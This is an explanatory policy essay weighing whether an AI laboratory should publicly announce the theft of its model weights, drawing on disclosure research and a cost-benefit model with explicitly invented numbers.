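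**The laboratory could set a date for full disclosure.** It could announce the theft, state what it is withholding and promise a full account in, say, 60 days. Prince implied with "yet" that the details about encryption would follow, but did not say when. A date gives suppliers a deadline, gives reporters a reason to wait, and makes it harder for the laboratory to suppress the story. But the thief also learns how long the secrecy will last, and some outsiders will treat it as a race, as DeBono did with the title.

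Someone who discovers a software flaw can wait to disclose it until most people have installed the fix. There is no equivalent point for a stolen model, so the laboratory needs to decide separately when to release each fact. It can describe how the thieves got in once it and the other companies with the same weakness have fixed the problem. If it withholds details of the model's hacking ability, it should release them well before free models match that ability. Otherwise, defenders will get the details only when any criminal can download an equally capable model.

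If a stolen model has an undisclosed ability to help with biological weapons, the laboratory should not promise to describe that ability by a set date, because no software update would make the description safe to publish.

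## How do the costs and benefits compare?

Whether a laboratory should add a public announcement to its private notices depends on whether the announcement would prevent more harm than it causes. Scholars have studied similar choices about software flaws, military secrets and scientific papers. Their work helps identify which factors matter, but it includes no estimates for a stolen model.

### Swire's four cases

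*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. It starts from two slogans that seem to contradict each other. Computer security specialists say there is "no security through obscurity", because outsiders who can examine a system will help find its faults, while military officers say "loose lips sink ships". Swire, a law professor and former US government privacy official, wrote in *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), a message to a security mailing list, that both slogans are often wrong.

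| | Little help to attackers | Much help to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Much help to defenders | Open source: publish | Information sharing: tell selected defenders |
| Little help to defenders | Public domain: secrecy achieves little | Military: keep it secret |

The parts of a theft announcement fall into different categories. Repeating what the developer has already said about the model's abilities belongs in the public domain category. Details of an unrepaired route into the laboratory would help both other laboratories and other thieves, so they belong under information sharing. An undisclosed ability to help with biological weapons belongs with military secrets. The news that a copy has been stolen, together with advice on what to do, is closest to the open source case if few attackers can reach the thief.

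Swire argues that secrecy works best against a first attack. A hidden minefield may stop the first patrol that tries to cross it, but a hacker can easily try the same firewall thousands of times and learn from each attempt. A laboratory's defences are somewhere in between, because a failed break-in can alert the staff, but attackers can keep probing from abroad at little personal risk. Hiding how the thief got in therefore gives the laboratory time for repairs, but probably wouldn't protect an unrepaired weakness for long.

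Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders more when there are many outside users, when a warning cannot be limited to the friendly ones, and when nobody can order them to act. These conditions hold for clinics, water utilities and volunteer software projects, but not for the large cloud companies, which a laboratory can telephone. Swire's model therefore supports a public warning for small defenders, provided that they can use it. But the open source argument also depends on disclosure leading people to design better defences, which is doubtful here because outsiders cannot repair a stolen model.

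Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, praised Swire's paper but noted that it ranks each factor only as high or low. He warned that defenders who underestimate how much attackers learn will make bad decisions, and Swire agreed that the amount is often hard to estimate. They also discussed how well information travels among criminals. If it travels quickly, most groups able to buy a stolen model will already know about the theft, so announcing it gives attackers little extra help. Shostack thought it hard to know how well this underground market for information works, and nobody has measured it for model weights.

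### Shevlane and Dafoe's factors

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether publishing AI research that people could misuse helps attackers or defenders more. They wrote after OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, when researchers on both sides of the debate over publishing such work were borrowing ideas from computer security.

They ask which attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by working it out or hearing it from other attackers, and which could apply it. They say the attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to use the knowledge but not to discover it.

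A theft announcement would probably help only a narrow range of attackers. A foreign intelligence service may already know about the theft, and a lone amateur could neither find the thief nor run a very large model. The announcement would help groups in between, such as a rich gang that has hardware but poor connections. The range would widen if the thief posted the files.

Shevlane and Dafoe ask similar questions about defenders' knowledge and skill. They also ask how many more people would work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread. These factors favor defenders when the problem is a software flaw, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many machines install it automatically.

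The case for disclosure is weaker for a stolen model. Updates remove some of the flaws the model could exploit, but many of the other precautions have to be taken one organization at a time, as when a clinic replaces an old server. A weakness in door locks that a researcher published in 2003 posed a similar problem. He showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys, one building at a time.

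Fraud is harder still to prevent. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. They exploited people's ability to recognise each other by voice, which is useful and which nobody can patch. A warning to distrust familiar voices would also make people doubt genuine calls.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases. That conclusion is hard to apply to announcing a theft. A research paper may come with code and technical insight, so it can do both more harm and more good than a plain announcement. An announcement can only warn people, and as Shevlane and Dafoe note, a warning is redundant if defenders already know about the danger.

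They also reject a common argument for publishing, that somebody else will soon publish the same thing or that earlier work already contains most of it. They say a researcher should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is a good reply to a laboratory that wants to reveal a secret ability because a competitor will probably reveal it within months. It has less force when the laboratory has already described the ability in its system card, because it can't take the description back. The same question counts against silence, because if every laboratory hid its thefts, outsiders could not learn how often they happen.

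### When do attackers already know enough?

In the closest formal model, from Shapiro and Siegel's *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (2010), a government knows about a weakness in a possible terrorist target, such as a chemical plant. Publishing the weakness makes terrorists more likely to know about the plant, but it can also make an attack less likely to succeed, because the owner and outside experts improve the defences.

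Here is a version with invented numbers. Terrorists will attack the plant if they know about the weakness. Publication raises the chance that they know to 90 per cent, but cuts an attack's chance of success from 50 per cent to 25. The chance of a successful attack after publication is

0.90 × 0.25 = 0.225.

Publishing is safer than silence only if there was already more than a 45 per cent chance that the terrorists knew. At 60 per cent, the risk from silence is 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30, which is higher than the risk from publishing. At 20 per cent, the risk from silence is 0.10, so silence is much safer.

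Shapiro and Siegel also explain why public exposure might improve security when a private warning does not. A plant's owner pays only part of the cost of an attack, so it has too little reason to spend money on protection unless the public or a regulator applies pressure. Their example is the large transformers in the American power grid, which can take months to replace. This weakness had existed for some time, but the industry became serious about stockpiling spares only after many articles drew attention to it. The timing doesn't prove that the articles were the cause.

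But they also found that protecting one target can send attackers to another. If the clinics that heed a warning become harder to attack and the criminals move on to clinics that ignored it, the warning prevents less harm than the number of protected clinics suggests.

Shapiro and Siegel say that when a government can share information selectively, the question is whether going fully public adds enough protection to justify the extra risk. A laboratory that has already sent private notices faces the same question.

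### A simple model with invented numbers

The following illustrative model compares harm under a public announcement with harm under private notice alone. All its numbers are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary.

The benefit of announcing is **rH**:

- *H* is the expected harm from the stolen copy after private notice.
- *r* is the share of that harm that only public notice would prevent.

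The cost is **C = nqh + dS**:

- *n* is the number of extra groups that start looking for the model because of the announcement.
- *q* is the chance that each of them obtains it.
- *h* is the harm that each then does.
- *d* is the rise in the chance of a second theft.
- *S* is the harm from a second theft.

Take H = 1,000, r = 5 per cent, n = 20, q = 1 per cent, h = 150, d = 1 per cent and S = 1,000. The benefit is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. The cost is

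20 × 0.01 × 150 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 30 + 10 = 40.

The laboratory should announce. Two changes show how easily the answer can move.

| Situation | r | n | Benefit | Cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 5% | 20 | 50 | 40 | Announce |
| Private notice has already protected most targets | 2% | 20 | 20 | 40 | Private notice only |
| The same, but the capability was already public | 2% | 5 | 20 | 17.5 | Announce |

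In the second row, a public warning adds less because the private warnings are good. Good private warnings would probably also reduce H, which would strengthen the case for silence. In the third row, fewer groups start looking because most of the interested ones already knew what such models can do.

The benefit and the cost become equal if r falls from its starting value of 5 per cent to 4, if d rises from 1 per cent to 2, or if q rises from 1 per cent to about 1.3. These changes are small, and no laboratory could estimate r, d or q precisely enough to rule them out.

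The cost-benefit model is more useful for showing which arguments matter. For example, a more dangerous AI model does not weaken the case for announcing its theft if H, h and S all rise in proportion. If all three rose tenfold, the starting values would give a benefit of 500 and a cost of 400, so the laboratory should still announce the theft. Shevlane and Dafoe make the same point, writing that a higher potential harm amplifies the consequences of disclosure in both directions.

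The answer can change with how much the public can do to protect itself. Suppose the danger is a biological weapon and r is only 0.5 per cent, because most people can't protect themselves. The benefit of an announcement is then 5 and the cost is 40. If the weapon were ten times as deadly, the figures would be 50 and 400, so the cost would still be eight times the benefit. The case for silence about a biological ability therefore depends more on the lack of useful precautions than on how many people the weapon could kill.

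The laboratory can also change the numbers by leaving details out of the announcement. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026), which studies an AI system that can reveal information to an attacker and a defender, proves that selective disclosure can sometimes help the defender as much as possible without helping the attacker. The proof shows only that such cases exist, and a theft announcement will usually involve a trade-off. Suppose a laboratory in the second row omits an ability that nobody has described publicly. That might cut n from 20 to 5 and the cost to 17.5. If the vaguer warning also lowered r from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent, the benefit would be 15 and silence would still be slightly better.

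### Adding the chance of a leak

So far, the model has assumed that silence lasts. Let L be the chance that the theft leaks later. Assume that a leak helps attackers as much as an announcement would have done, but that defenders lose half the benefit because they hear late. The net value of announcing now is rH − C, and the net value of silence is L(rH/2 − C). Subtracting the second from the first gives the gain from announcing now:

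rH(1 − L/2) − C(1 − L).

With rH = 20 and C = 40, as in the second row of the table, this becomes

20 − 10L − 40 + 40L = 30L − 20.

The gain from announcing is zero when L, the probability of a leak, is 2/3. If L is higher, the laboratory should announce even though the announcement by itself does more harm than good, because most of the harm would happen anyway.

In the earlier example, a secret shared by 100 people had a 70 per cent chance of leaking within six months, which is just high enough to favour announcing the theft here. With 20 people the chance was 21 per cent, so silence is clearly better.

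The result also depends on how harmful the leak is. If a leak did one and a half times as much harm as an announcement, the laboratory should announce once L passed 40 per cent. If it did only half as much harm, the gain from announcing would be (rH − C)(1 − L/2), which is negative for every value of L when the cost is greater than the benefit. The laboratory should then not announce, even if a leak were certain.

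A laboratory also can't withdraw an announcement once it has made one. This favours a short delay if investigators are about to learn something that would change the decision, such as whether the thief has posted the files. It doesn't favour waiting for months, because announcing helps defenders less as time passes.

### Which inputs have evidence behind them?

| Input | Closest evidence | What it supports |
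|---|---|---|
| r, share prevented only by public notice | Breach notification laws; Anthropic's search after OpenAI's disclosure | Public notice can prompt action, but no percentage carries over |
| n, extra groups looking | Al-Zawahiri's message; the Mythos Preview group | Publicity can direct attention, but nobody has counted the groups |
| q, chance of obtaining the model | FireEye's stolen tools; the Shadow Brokers | Probably low until somebody posts the files |
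| d, rise in the chance of a second theft | The Mythos Preview incident | Almost nothing, including whether d is above zero |
| L, chance of a leak | OpenAI's 2023 breach; the Trenchant case | Secrets do come out, but successful secrets are missing from the record |
| H, h and S, amounts of harm | None from a weight theft | Guesses |

The 5 per cent used for r is close to the 6.1 per cent estimated for breach notification laws, but this is a coincidence and does not support using 5 per cent.

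The harm figures depend on how soon free models catch up, and h may be much lower for some tasks than for others. CBS News reports that Moonshot AI accepts that its Kimi K3 model trails the top American models overall but claims that it consistently beats some leading closed models in certain categories. A group that only wanted help with tasks in those categories would gain little from a stolen copy of one of those closed models.

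*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop summary, gives another reason to distrust borrowed numbers. Participants suggested that a risk model's structure is often more useful to share than its values, which may be sensitive and may not suit another setting. A laboratory could keep the formulas above but would have to replace every number. It could then test which guesses change the answer and have its investigators look into those first.

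### What the model omits

The largest benefit of announcing that this comparison omits is accountability. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) cites research finding that injuries at American mines fell after their operators had to disclose safety records in financial filings. If public embarrassment made laboratories guard their weights better, an announcement could lower the chance of a second theft. In the second row of the table, changing d from 1 per cent to minus 1 per cent would reduce the cost from 40 to 20, equal to the benefit. But the mining rule required every covered operator to report regularly, and one announcement by one laboratory may have a much weaker effect.

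The model also leaves out the losses caused by defenders' precautions. A clinic that takes its booking system offline loses appointments, whether or not an attack was coming. With the starting values, announcing is better by only 10 units, so the result would reverse if unnecessary precautions caused losses of more than 10 units.

A third problem is that the model adds up harm to everyone, while the laboratory makes the decision and has its own interests. Swire later treated competition as a separate motive in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. A company may keep information secret because that helps it in the market, even when disclosure would improve security. A laboratory would lose customers and face lawsuits after an announcement, but clinics and their patients would suffer much of the harm from silence. So a laboratory that weighed only the harm to itself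 would probably stay silent too often.

Officials have a similar bias. Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 American homeland security officials and found that 53 per cent thought a political backlash very likely if they released information about a weakness and somebody then attacked it. Forty per cent gave the risk of backlash a lot of weight in deciding what to share. An official who says nothing is less likely to be blamed, because few people will trace an attack on a clinic to a warning it never received.

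Legal protection for companies that report early might reduce the bias, as participants in the risk modelling workshop suggested, but it could also backfire. Shapiro and Siegel cite a Congressional Research Service analysis of critical infrastructure, which found that protection from liability makes firms more willing to tell the government about weaknesses but less likely to fix them.

Finally, averages are a poor guide to rare catastrophes. The figure of 150 for h could mean that every group that gets the stolen model does moderate damage. It could also mean that 999 groups in 1,000 do no harm and one does 150,000 units. Both give the same result in the calculation, although a government might reasonably accept much more expected harm of the first kind to avoid a small chance of the second. The estimate is also far less reliable in the second case, because nobody could distinguish a one-in-1,000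 chance of catastrophe from a one-in-500 chance using the available evidence. If the true chance is one in 500, h is 300, the cost rises from 40 to 70, and silence becomes better than announcing in the starting case.

The thief's own copy might also cause a catastrophe, which would raise H. That strengthens the case for announcing only if a public warning could help prevent the catastrophe. A warning is more likely to help against an attack on hospital computers than against a new disease.
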